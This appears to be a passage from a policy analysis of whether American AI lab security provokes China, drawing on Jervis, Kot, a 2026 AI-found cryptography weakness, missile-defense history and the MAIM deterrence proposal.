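The two versions of China look the same today, but a general American retreat would transform one and barely affect the other. Leaving the labs unguarded would make little difference to either. Hardening them could therefore provoke little reaction even if most of China's AI ambition is a response to America, because lab security may be only a small part of what Beijing reacts to.

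The claim that American restraint would achieve little is harder to support, because it requires a high floor, meaning that China would make most of the same effort whatever Washington did. The record supports a high floor for China's use of AI in its economy and government, but in chips, China's reaction to American pressure has clearly added a good deal. The example also holds that pressure constant. In practice Washington responds to China too, so a reactive China would be more dangerous than the table suggests.

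Even if China's AI ambition had entirely its own causes, lab security could still affect China's choices. A company that could no longer steal a model might spend more on its own research, even if it didn't feel threatened by the security.

### Jervis on the Soviet Union

Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, asked much the same question about the Soviet Union. He reasoned that if the Cold War was a security dilemma, both superpowers should have been preoccupied with defense, been open to ways of reducing tension, and passed up chances to expand unless they thought their safety required it. One alternative he considered was that domestic politics drove each side, so that the Cold War came more from independent national policies than from the two countries' reactions to each other.

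He warned that behavior alone rarely shows why a state acted, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Scholars have to look in the archives for what leaders wanted. From the evidence available by 2001, he concluded that winning Stalin's cooperation would have been extremely difficult. Stalin had taken opportunities to expand in Iran, Turkey and Korea, and he needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, a need that American goodwill could not have met.

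Stalin's successors were less hostile to coexistence, but they believed that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along. When John F. Kennedy met Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, he objected to Soviet efforts to eliminate free systems in countries associated with the United States. Khrushchev replied that communism would triumph because of how societies develop, and that nobody could stop the spread of ideas. An agreement to preserve the status quo made little sense to a leader who believed this.

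American leaders would gladly have kept the status quo, but they did not think that was possible, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence instead. Jervis called this a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides may be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but an obstacle harder to remove than mistrust prevents the bargain. He judged that the root of the Cold War was at best a clash of social systems. The Cold War ended only after Mikhail Gorbachev stopped seeing world politics as a class struggle.

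The arms competition was a partial exception. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could retaliate even after an American first strike. From then on, Jervis argued, "nightmares of inferiority" drove both governments more than any hope of gain. He thought greater empathy and political ingenuity could have moved them toward their common interest in limiting weapons, so the arms competition was avoidable even though the rivalry had independent causes.

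China could likewise want AI for its own reasons and still be drawn into an avoidable race over the systems that each country fears the other will build first. The comparison is limited because Soviet leaders hoped to see other countries change their social systems, whereas wanting productive factories does not threaten any government. Jervis also had Soviet records that became available after the Cold War, but outsiders have no comparable records of what Xi and his colleagues say to each other about AI.

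### AI in general and superintelligence

Most of the record is about AI in general, but the worst fears in both countries are about superintelligence. A government can want AI in every factory without planning to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a skeptic. They argue about whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the labs think it is close, and whether investors are paying for it. The answer may well differ for each group.

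Chinese policymakers' commitment to AGI looks modest but is growing. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the five-year plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, though only as something to explore. Johanna Costigan argues in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", meaning AI with a wide range of uses rather than a humanlike mind. She also notes that AGI did not appear in the government's annual work report, which suggests that the goal is distant.

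Costigan writes that this mention is as close as the planners come to AGI, but in a list of brain science projects they also promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This fits the argument of *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, that leading state-funded institutes are pursuing AGI by a different route from large language models. *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how the institutes place AI in real environments to learn from its surroundings, with Wuhan as a test bed. An analyst who looked only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI could miss such work. Still, it is a research program rather than a crash project, and its stated goal is AGI, not superintelligence.

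Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he hopes to create AGI, and Alibaba has its roadmap toward superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November LessWrong post, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improving AI as a plain idea. The writer's impression is that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that China hopes to use self-improvement to reach AGI "without looking like it". If self-improvement works, a company that aimed only for AGI might go on to reach superintelligence.

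A lack of means may also explain why China is not visibly racing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction to the constraints on their industry as well as to Beijing's priorities. In the five-year plan, officials promise only feasibility studies for the largest computing clusters. If a chip shortage is keeping China out of a race to superintelligence, its present conduct is weak evidence of what its leaders would do with more chips.

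Chinese officials and state media have also begun to discuss the dangers more openly. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Xi said during his visit to Washington that AI must remain under human control, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, but neither agreed to slow down. In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China analyst cited by jacquesthibs, considers it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may express only the journal's view, and it did not include a call to slow down.

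The warning is ambiguous evidence about what Chinese leaders want. Leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion have reason to avoid one, but also to make sure the United States doesn't reach one first.

The case that China has its own reasons to pursue the technology is therefore strong for AI in general, moderate for AGI and weak for superintelligence. If Chinese leaders have little desire of their own to build superintelligence, a state push for it would have to come mostly from fear of an American push. American restraint could then make China less likely to build it, unless Chinese companies pursue it anyway out of their own ambition.

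## Whether a rival can tell protection from preparation

If a Chinese push for superintelligence would come mostly from fear of an American one, it matters a lot how Chinese observers interpret the security around American labs. This is the first point on which the three views disagree. The spiral view assumes that a rival can't tell protection from preparation for dominance, or won't trust the difference. The theft view, like the deterrence model it resembles, tends to assume that the rival recognizes the security as purely protective. On the third view, the rival's interpretation matters less because China would build AI either way.

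In his four worlds, Jervis treats whether defense can be distinguished from offense mainly as a property of weapons. For security measures at a lab, it is more useful to ask which kinds of state would take them.

### What a measure can reveal

A security measure reveals intent only if expansionist states and security seekers would choose it at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other side is expansionist, and that 90 percent of expansionists and 80 percent of security seekers would encrypt their model weights. Among 1,000 states with these proportions, 270 expansionists and 560 security seekers would encrypt, so seeing encryption raises the rival's estimate only to about 33 percent (270 of 830).

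If 90 percent of expansionists but only 40 percent of security seekers would choose a measure, the rival would see it from 270 expansionists and 280 security seekers. Its estimate of the chance that it faces an expansionist would then rise to about 49 percent.

| Expansionists that take the measure | Security seekers that take it | Belief if the rival sees it | Belief if the rival sees that it is missing |
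|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| 90% | 40% | 49% | 7% |

When nearly every state takes a measure, a rival learns more from its absence than from its presence. In the first row, a government could cut the rival's suspicion from 30 to 18 percent by leaving its weights unencrypted, but that would make them easy to steal.

A rival's conclusion depends on the rates it believes, even if they are wrong. Suppose 80 percent of security seekers would let an intelligence agency test their models, but Chinese analysts think only 40 percent would. After seeing such tests, the analysts would put the chance that the state is not a security seeker at 49 percent, when it should be 33 percent. Learning more about the tests wouldn't correct this error, because they are wrong about how peaceful states behave.

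Weak signals can also add up. Five measures like the one in the first row would together raise the rival's belief to about 44 percent if each were independent evidence, but they seldom are, because a company that encrypts its weights usually screens its staff too. An analyst who counts every new precaution as separate evidence of ambition will therefore become too suspicious.

### Kot on civilian and military technology

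In an Oxford master's thesis of May 2025, Kot explains the AI competition between the United States and China mainly in terms of dual-use distinguishability, which is how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, an expansionist state can pass off military work as civilian, and a peaceful state can't prove that its work really is civilian.

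Earlier writers attributed the difficulty mostly to the technology. Kot describes a framework by Alan Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI, that considers a model's inputs, its capabilities, the tasks people give it and where they deploy it. Data, algorithms and chips suit military and civilian purposes equally well, and a highly capable model moves easily from one use to another. Kot thinks this account is incomplete because states react differently to the same technology depending on who has it. Taiwan has long dominated the making of advanced chips, but this worries Washington less than China's more recent rise.

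Kot therefore adds two features of the country that has the technology: how far its private companies are subordinate to the state, and how far its civilian and military industries share technologies, factories and people. The closer these ties are, the harder it is for foreigners to believe that a civilian product will stay civilian.

Kot traces both features in China from Mao's planned economy to the present, and follows American export controls from the 1990s onward. For much of that time, Washington approved sales of dual-use goods to civilian users and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As the lines between Chinese companies, the state and the army blurred, especially under Xi, American officials found this policy harder to apply. Checking who really uses a product is slow and costly, and a blacklisted company can reappear under another name.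 He concludes that the blurring helped move Washington from restricting particular users to restricting the whole country.

The chip controls of October 2022 then led to a dispute over American intent. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said they were not designed to stifle China's modernization, while an analyst whom Kot quotes saw them as an attempt to stop China from becoming an economic peer.

Kot acknowledges that a single case is weak support for a general theory and can encourage a false contrast between American free markets and Chinese state capitalism. He also says the link may be spurious, because American officials might have come to fear China for other reasons and only then begun to suspect every Chinese company of military ties.

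The thesis is also limited as evidence about lab security because it shows how Americans interpret China, and it concerns the uses of a technology rather than its protection. It supports the idea that governments consider who controls a technology as well as what it does, but it can't show whether a Chinese analyst would mistake a lab's security measures for a weapons program.

Still, Kot's two features can be applied to the United States. He cites scholars who find that the American national security technology sector is larger and more mature than China's, and mixes public and private institutions more deeply. Chinese analysts have regarded it as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. The June 2026 memorandum tied AI companies more closely to the Pentagon and the NSA, so by Kot's reasoning American labs' intentions became harder to judge that year, even if each security measure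 was purely protective. If Chinese officials also generalize from particular companies to the whole country, as American officials did, they may overlook careful distinctions between one lab's security and another's.

### Six measures as an outsider sees them

| Measure | What an outsider sees | What it hides | Which reading it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting weights | A published policy at most | Whether the encryption works | Neither |
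| Guarding data centers | Fences, guards, and the size and power supply of the site | What the machines are training | Neither, unless soldiers do the guarding |
| Screening staff | Job requirements, rejected applicants, researchers who leave | The reasons for each refusal | Protection, unless the rules single out a nationality |
| Secret government testing | Delayed releases and press leaks | The results, and who else in government gets them | Preparation, moderately |
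| Military use of the models | Contracts and official speeches | The actual tasks and their limits | Preparation, more strongly |
| Withholding research | Fewer papers, or a notice that something is missing | The method, and who has it | Either, depending on what the lab tells the public |

These are judgments about how a reasonable observer should respond, and a frightened one might respond differently.

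An observer can learn little from a lab's encryption and physical guards, because a company that sells chatbots wants them as much as a weapons laboratory does. What an observer can learn from staff screening depends on what the lab screens for. Checking applicants for undisclosed employers reveals little, since trading firms do it too, but a country whose nationals are barred can infer that the lab regards it as the threat. It still can't infer from the rule whether the lab's government wants safety or supremacy.

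Secret testing is more ambiguous, since measuring how well a model can break into computers is useful both for securing computers and for attacking them, and the NSA does both. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

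This should partly reassure Beijing, because a government interested only in winning would have little reason to hold back its own companies' models. But the government kept both the tests and the restraint secret, so it got no credit abroad for the restraint until a journalist wrote about it. Outsiders also can't rule out that the agency that tested a model still has access to it after it is withdrawn from the market.

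Military use is the clearest sign of preparation, though most states seeking only security would also give their armies a useful new tool. American writers have openly advocated military use. In August, Bearman (2026) called in *AI-Cyber Operations* for government and industry to create the safeguards that would let the United States take the lead in AI cyber operations. Ten days earlier, the caption to a video from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, *From the PRISM scandal to AI weaponization* (2026), had accused Washington of weaponizing cyber operations to advance "technological hegemony".

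Military use also changes what the other measures protect. If the armed forces use a model for hacking, the encryption around it protects a weapon. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles raised the same difficulty in 1973, when they protected an army attacking across the Suez Canal.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Withheld research became a practical problem at the end of 2026. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

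The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had planned to switch their own systems to the new standards in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

All of this has a good protective reason. Much of the internet still relies on the older cryptography, and publishing a way to break it would help attackers before defenders could upgrade. But the same facts also fit a more alarming account, in which two American companies found a way to read other people's secrets and took it to their country's codebreakers.

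A rival can't tell which account is true from what Anthropic has published and withheld. In July the company published new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30 the company also disclosed a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers considered it impractical. So Anthropic published attacks that endangered nobody and withheld the ones that might. A responsible lab would do this, but a codebreaking agency would want the same, since an attack that works on no system in use has no intelligence value.

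The public warning is better evidence. On December 2 the NSA had described unspecified discoveries by AI companies as a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum standards. Anyone who follows that advice, including the Chinese government, removes the weakness a codebreaker would want to exploit.

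To continue the invented example, suppose that 80 percent of security seekers would issue such a warning but only 20 percent of expansionists would. The warning would then lower the rival's belief that the state is expansionist from 30 percent to about 10 percent. The 20 percent figure may be too low, because an expansionist state also has secrets to protect and would want to warn its own banks and ministries if others might soon find the same weakness. Chinese researchers are certainly doing related work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers at Chinese and Finnish universities, who credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. These may not be the same kind of flaw that the American labs found. But if half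 of expansionists would issue the warning, the rival's belief would fall only to about 21 percent.

The delay before the warning weakens the reassurance further. VandeHei writes that the administration and the labs had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Because the companies withheld the dates, a foreign government can't work out how long American agencies knew before they told everyone else. Upgrading also protects only future messages, so an agency that had already recorded encrypted traffic could still try to read it later.

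Outsiders also cannot tell how powerful the discovery is. According to VandeHei, the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A foreign intelligence service would care a great deal about whether the labs had already broken encryption or only thought they could.

Officials then reinforced both readings. Caputo and his colleagues quote Clayton, the intelligence director, as saying that the companies should act in the interest of "the American people and the world". In the same statement, Clayton called their cooperation with the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security".

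The next steps may matter more than the announcement. Xinhua's *로이터통신 "美 국가안보국, AI 기업의 암호기술 연구 제한 검토 중"* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, stated that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped sensitive cryptography work at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less certain that all three had. One reason he gave for the request was that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, a motive unrelated to dominance.

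A real pause would be fairly strong evidence of protection, since it would give up codebreaking gains. The NSA is instead considering a duty to report major advances in AI codebreaking, and The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that it may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research. The research could then continue out of sight among cleared staff who report to the NSA. A Chinese observer could reasonably see that as the start of a state program, although clearances would also make theft harder.

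### How other countries reacted

The early Chinese coverage was calm. On December 3 Xinhua, the state news agency, ran a feature, 杨 (2026), *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解*, whose headline presents the American warning as a call to upgrade encryption against AI. *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, opened with the technology companies' appeal for everyone to adopt stronger encryption quickly. Four days later, Xinhua reported the proposed NSA restrictions without criticism.

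In August, China Daily accused the United States of seeking hegemony when the subject was AI in cyber operations, whereas Chinese state media reported a security warning simply as a security warning. We would expect this contrast if Chinese observers distinguish between measures. But the evidence is a handful of items from a single week, partly based on foreign news reports, and the tone of news coverage is a poor guide to what an intelligence service tells the leadership.

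Some of the open unease came from allies. Germany's cybersecurity agency evidently took the danger seriously, since it issued a similar call for stronger encryption (Teraz.sk, *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI*, 2026). Yet EU countries feared that they were not getting full information from Washington, according to a Politico report relayed by Zerkalo.az in *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). Clark and Roussi (2026) reported in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that by December 7, European officials and researchers were worried about having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of their own digital security.

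The Europeans could accept that a measure was protective and still dislike depending on the country that controlled the information. They were not accusing Washington of planning an attack. A rival such as China has the same complaint and less reason to trust the United States, so it would be uneasy even if it read American motives correctly.

### Evidence that rivals draw the distinction

It would be better evidence if China responded differently to different measures. China keeps its own lists of restricted foreign companies, which Kot describes as partly modeled on the American ones. If Beijing penalized American labs that work for the Pentagon but not equally well-guarded labs that don't, it would be distinguishing military use from security. If it treated both the same, that would suggest it judges the country as a whole. Commercial motives could confuse the comparison, so the labs compared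 would need to compete with Chinese companies to a similar degree.

If Chinese spending, secrecy or espionage changed after an announcement of military use but not after a round of security hardening, that would also suggest that Beijing can tell protection from preparation. In 2026 Washington announced so many measures at once that their effects are hard to separate. Analysts could improve this test by writing down beforehand which measures they expect to alarm Beijing.

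China may well speed up its own move to post-quantum cryptography, but this would not show how it interprets the NSA's actions, because it should do so whether it believes the NSA was being helpful or suspects the agency of reading its communications. Internal assessments would be far more useful, particularly any in which Chinese analysts discussed a harmless explanation for an American measure and gave reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

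## Missile defense as a precedent

Missile defense is an earlier case of an American defense that alarmed a rival, and historians can already read Soviet papers about it, whereas China's internal assessments of American lab security may stay secret for decades. Since the 1960s the United States has repeatedly proposed, limited and revived systems for shooting down ballistic missiles. Moscow and Beijing have both called these systems threats, even though an interceptor can't destroy a city or seize territory. Researchers can compare what the two governments said with what they built, and ask how much of it they would have built anyway.

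### Why a shield can threaten

Under nuclear deterrence, a government refrains from attacking because enough of its rival's weapons would survive to devastate it in return. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, defined a first-strike capability as the power to eliminate the weapons a rival would retaliate with. Missile defense can help provide that capability by intercepting missiles that the first strike fails to destroy.

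Suppose, with invented numbers, that state B has 200 missiles with one warhead each and state A has a shield that can stop 30 warheads.

| Situation | Warheads B fires | Warheads A stops | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first with everything | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| A attacks first and destroys 90% of B's missiles; A has no shield | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The same attack, but A has the shield | 20 | 20 | 0 |
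| The same attack and shield, but each of B's missiles carries ten warheads | 200 | 30 | 170 |

The shield is nearly useless if B attacks first, but it stops everything B has left if A attacks first. In a 1983 estimate, American intelligence analysts reasoned similarly that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defenses against a large, intact American attack, but would value them against American retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike.

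Real interceptors sometimes miss. If they had an 80 percent chance of stopping each of the 20 surviving warheads, four would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 would be about 1 percent. A sensible leader of state A would not start a war on those odds. But B's planners don't know how well the shield works or how much A will expand it, so they prepare for the worst case.

B can respond by putting more warheads on each missile, as in the last row. This restores B's ability to retaliate, but A may see it as a threat, because a missile with ten warheads can also destroy several of A's missiles in a surprise attack.

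### McNamara's warning and the treaty of 1972

McNamara gave the best-known account of the problem in a September 1967 speech. He said that if the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, the Soviet Union would be strongly motivated to enlarge its offensive forces until they canceled the advantage. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" in the speech, which Canada Declassified summarizes in *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put it more strongly, predicting that the Soviet Union would be "forced to react" and that the system would therefore not meaningfully reduce the damage from a Soviet attack.

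McNamara then announced, in the same speech, a lighter ABM system meant to defend against China. He had not always worried about action and reaction. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, quotes him advising President Kennedy in 1962 to double any estimate of the strategic forces the country needed.

Soviet leaders did not at first accept that a defense could be dangerous. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara explained the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused". McNamara later recalled that Kosygin insisted defense was moral and offense immoral. The Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow, and Kosygin saw them as a precaution that should worry only an attacker, much as Senator Connally had seen NATO.

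Within five years the Soviet government had agreed to strict limits. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites of up to 100 interceptors, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States shut down its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976.

The treaty is a useful test of McNamara's theory. If fear of defenses had been the main reason for building offensive weapons, limiting defenses should have slowed the buildup. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told Congress in June 1972 that the treaty reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive systems. But Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, writing in a Stimson Center collection on multiple warheads, note that each superpower had at least 10,000 deployed warheads by the end of the Cold War. Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, said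 the Soviets built up whether the United States did or not. The treaty may have prevented an even larger buildup, but it did not remove the other reasons for one.

### The dispute over multiple warheads

Much of that growth came from missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The United States deployed them first, in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. People still disagree about whether missile defense was the reason.

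American officials often described their work on offensive weapons as a response to Soviet missile defense. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that the Air Force accelerated its work on decoys and similar devices in 1961, as intelligence agencies updated their estimates of Soviet ABM capability. In 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress that MIRVs were a hedge in case the Soviet Union installed interceptors around a number of cities. He also worried that the Soviets would convert the "Tallinn" system, a network of anti-aircraft missiles, to shoot down ballistic missiles. Tallinn turned out to be a defense against aircraft, so the United States was responding partly to a missile defense that did not exist.

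In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a senator that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no ABM system. By then the ABM Treaty had limited Soviet defenses for two years, and American deployment had continued. Schlesinger said the United States was deploying the warheads in case the Soviets broke the treaty.

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter rejected this account. He argued that several warheads falling together were enough to overwhelm a defense, and that aiming each one separately made sense only for hitting scattered targets. Ron Tammen's 1973 history similarly traced the idea of putting separately aimed warheads on the Minuteman missile to 1962 and 1963, when planners wanted a cheap way to cover more targets. McNamara had given both reasons, overwhelming defenses and covering more targets, in a 1967 magazine interview. Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*,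 collects these statements and finds that some of the debaters contradicted themselves. He adds that Nixon and Kissinger feared how hawks in Congress and the Pentagon would react if they gave the weapons up, a motive nobody mentioned in the hearings. Green and Long give more weight to foreign policy, arguing that officials feared restraint would make the balance appear to tilt toward Moscow and unsettle American allies.

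The Soviet side is also disputed. In the Stimson collection, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that the American lead drove Moscow to follow. According to a review of their account in South Asian Voices, the early Soviet ABM program prompted the United States to develop MIRVs, which pressed the Soviet Union to develop its own.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, traces the Soviet decision to an internal argument instead. His essay *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, describes a "small civil war" in the late 1960s. The military wanted large numbers of cheap missiles in weakly protected silos, which it would have had to fire first. Its opponents wanted hardened silos and a strategy of retaliation, and the Defense Council sided with them in July 1969. If only a handful of some 200 heavy missiles would survive an attack,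 it made sense for each to carry ten warheads. Podvig writes that missile defense "was not a factor in the decision at all", because the Soviets already knew that simple decoys could defeat it.

Americans nevertheless took the new missiles for first-strike weapons. Podvig estimates that the missiles could have destroyed at most about 20 percent of American Minuteman silos during the 1970s.

Missile defense therefore looks like a real but partial cause of the American program and a doubtful cause of the Soviet one. It gave officials a respectable argument for weapons they also wanted for targeting, cost savings and prestige, so a rival's stated reasons can't be taken at face value. If Beijing announced a new program as an answer to American lab security, the announcement alone would not show that the security had caused the program.

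### The Soviet response to Star Wars

President Ronald Reagan proposed a much more ambitious shield in March 1983. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called Star Wars, researched ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to remove their ability to retaliate after an American first strike.

Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, compared such statements with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior defense industry adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers show that the Soviet government took little practical notice at first. None of the roughly 20 meetings its Military Industrial Commission scheduled for the third quarter of 1983 concerned the American plan. An expert commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov later concluded that prototypes of laser and similar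 weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

The Soviet defense industry was more enthusiastic, because SDI helped it get money. In July 1985 it won approval for two large research programs, one for ground-based defenses and one for space weapons, though most of the projects in them were older than SDI. Industry officials even included the *Mir* space station, probably to secure its funding. A separate plan for an aircraft-launched anti-satellite weapon was a response to an American program other than SDI. The government approved it two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon.

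Soviet priorities changed once arms control talks sped up. In 1987 the Soviet Union prepared to launch *Skif-DM*, a test spacecraft for a future laser weapon. Since the summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, officials had worried about how the launch would look, so they canceled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Podvig thinks the failure probably spared Moscow a diplomatic setback.

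By then the Soviet military had found that it could respond more cheaply by building missiles that could get past the shield. Engineers studied faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings, and a "modular" version of the heaviest Soviet missile that would split into eight parts early in its flight. They also planned anti-satellite weapons to attack the shield's parts in space. The government kept most of the missile measures as contingency plans in case talks failed. Knowing it could defeat the shield, it dropped its demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty in 1987 eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

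Some Americans credit SDI with bankrupting or frightening the Soviet Union into ending the Cold War. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt it had played some part. Podvig finds no evidence that the Soviet response added substantially to military spending, and he concludes that SDI obstructed arms control and strengthened officials who benefited from confrontation. His evidence is strong on spending and weapons programs but weaker on what Gorbachev privately feared, because it draws on the papers of a defense industry adviser.

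The episode supports only part of the spiral model. The shield caused suspicion and gave Soviet weapons designers an opportunity, but expert assessment and negotiation stopped the exchange from escalating. The Soviets' own countermeasures also reassured their officials more than American statements about SDI's purpose did.

### From the 2002 withdrawal to Golden Dome

President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002, saying the country needed defenses against small attacks by states such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never come into force. This let Russia keep its heavy missiles. A few weeks earlier the two presidents had signed a treaty to cut each side's deployed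 strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, so the end of the ABM Treaty did not set off an immediate buildup.

In March 2018, Putin announced new weapons, including the heavy Sarmat missile, the Avangard glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He presented them as an answer to American missile defenses and complained that nobody had listened to Russia's earlier warnings. The United States had 44 long-range interceptors at the time, far too few to stop a full Russian attack.

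Putin's explanation is partly right for Avangard, but the reaction began long before 2002. Podvig's documents show that Soviet designers proposed a glide vehicle called Albatros in 1987 as another way to defeat SDI, which was never built. They flew it twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 as a response to the new American program. Russia developed Sarmat partly because it needed to replace its aging Soviet heavy missiles. Podvig suggests that Sarmat could even be calming if it lets Russian officials argue that American defenses are useless.

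Golden Dome, which Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, departs from the American policy of defending only against small attacks. The order called for a shield that would also stop attacks from "peer" adversaries, partly by using interceptors in space. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly called the plan deeply destabilizing, and China's foreign ministry urged Washington to abandon it, though the Kremlin's spokesman initially called it a matter of American sovereignty. That September, Putin offered to observe the limits of the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty for a year after it expired in February 2026, but warned that American interceptors in space could undo this restraint.

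It is too early to attribute any new weapon to Golden Dome. Russia announced tests of its nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo in October 2025, but Putin had presented both in 2018. China's nuclear expansion was also well under way before Golden Dome, and analysts had found large new missile silo fields in satellite images in 2021. A weapon designed in response to Golden Dome could hardly have entered service by the end of 2026, so the evidence so far is mostly statements.

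Chinese advocates of multiple warheads had cited American missile defense for years before Golden Dome. *Mo’ MIRVs, mo’ problems*, The Strategist's review of the Stimson collection, says this justification "doesn't really pass muster". In the collection, Jeffrey Lewis attributes China's slow adoption of multiple warheads more to a wish to demonstrate technical mastery than to missile defense. Golden Dome could strengthen the justification, since a shield against major powers would threaten China's relatively small force more than Russia's.

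### MAIM and the power to sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied the logic of mutual vulnerability to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argued that any major power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI system that could dominate it, and that this threat could deter both sides from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

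In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe how states would watch each other for an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. If a rival began one, a state would start with limited interference, such as covertly degrading a training run, and move up to physical attacks on data centers if the rival persisted. They think both sides could do this because the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and security at most labs is "remarkably lax".

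Under MAIM, sabotage has the role that retaliation has in nuclear deterrence, except that it comes before the rival has a finished weapon. Hardening a data center is therefore comparable to missile defense, because a country whose data centers could survive any attack could pursue superintelligence without fear of being stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI development against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They warn that an opaque and heavily hardened race would invite panic.

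### Theft and sabotage need different defenses

The same advice does not apply to theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* pairs deterrence with a plan to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly by securing model weights, according to Hatz's (2025) review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. A lab that followed both recommendations would encrypt its weights, limit outgoing data and screen its staff, but it would not bury its data centers or surround them with air defenses.

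In practice, hardening against theft and hardening against sabotage overlap. An intruder who can reach the weights can often corrupt them, so strict isolation protects against both theft and covert sabotage. Staff screening keeps out agents who would copy files or damage a training run. But good security also hides what a project is doing, while MAIM requires rivals to know when a recursion has begun.

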